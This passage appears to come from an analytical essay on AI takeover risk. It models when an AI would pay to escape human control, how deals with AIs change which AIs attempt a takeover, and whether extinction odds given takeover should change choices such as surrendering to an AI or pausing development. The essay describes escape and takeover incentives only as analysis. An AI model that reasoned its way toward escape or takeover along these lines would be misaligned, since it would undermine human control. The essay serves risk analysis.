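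An AI can also spend its wealth on a takeover. In the earlier shutdown example, an AI with a 60 per cent chance of escaping human control, and the same earnings under human control as in freedom, would give up at most 9.15 steps of reward to escape. Suppose people raise its pay by a tenth, and it spends the money on computers that raise its chance of success to 70 per cent. Compliance is now worth about 5 steps more, but an escape attempt is worth 9.9 steps more. The most the AI would give up to escape rises to about 14 steps, so the payment has made a takeover more attractive. People could avoid this by paying in something that gives the AI little power until much later, if it trusted them to pay.

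Deals may also prevent some of the deadliest takeovers. Redwood Research expects impatient AIs to be more willing to accept deals, and these AIs would also lose the most by sparing people. If they accept, the AIs that still attempt a takeover will tend to be patient ones, which have less to lose by sparing people. A good system of payments could therefore lower both the chance of takeover and the chance of extinction given takeover.

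### Does the difference matter for decisions?

Greenblatt doubts that the distinction matters much. In notes for Redwood Research, he writes that your actions probably shouldn't depend much on whether you expect a takeover to kill 25 or 90 per cent of people, or to have a 10 or 90 per cent chance of causing extinction. Humanity would lose its power either way, and the future would probably be much worse. Christiano takes a similar view in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*. He considers a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of billions of deaths unacceptably high, and he also cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation.

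Shulman's objection to Soares, that most people care more about their families' survival than about distant galaxies, also counts against this view. Soares answered that many people say they care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, but would realise on reflection that they were wrong.

Soares may be right about some people, but he offers no evidence that most would change their minds. People's present priorities also matter when they decide what risks to accept.

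We can make the disagreement exact by giving extinction a badness of 1 and survival without power a badness of b. If e is the chance of extinction given takeover, the expected badness of a takeover is

e + (1 − e)b.

For someone who thinks losing the future is almost as bad as extinction, b might be 0.95. Raising e from 10 to 90 per cent then raises the badness of a takeover only from 0.955 to 0.995, so disagreement about e matters little. For someone who mainly wants their family to live, b might be 0.1, and the same change raises the badness from 0.19 to 0.91.

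Even 0.19 is terrible. Both people should want to prevent a takeover if they can do so with little sacrifice, and Greenblatt is right about that decision. The decision is different when people have to choose between losing power and risking death.

Suppose an AI demands that humanity surrender. If people fight, they have a 30 per cent chance of keeping control, a 50 per cent chance of extinction and a 20 per cent chance of surviving without power. The table gives the expected badness of each choice:

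| | Surrender, if 10% likely to cause extinction | Surrender, if 90% likely to cause extinction | Fight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.69 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

Someone who cares most about the long-term future would fight in either case, so Greenblatt's advice holds for them. But someone who cares most about staying alive would surrender to the AI that would probably spare people and fight the one that probably wouldn't, so their choice depends on the chance of extinction given takeover.

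A pause in AI development could present a less dramatic version of this choice. Suppose a pause would halve the chance of takeover but delay medical advances that would have saved 100 million people. If we count only deaths from extinction in a world of eight billion, forecaster A expects the pause to save 720 million lives and would support it. Forecaster B expects it to save 80 million and would oppose it, unless B valued keeping control of the future at least as much as another 20 million lives.
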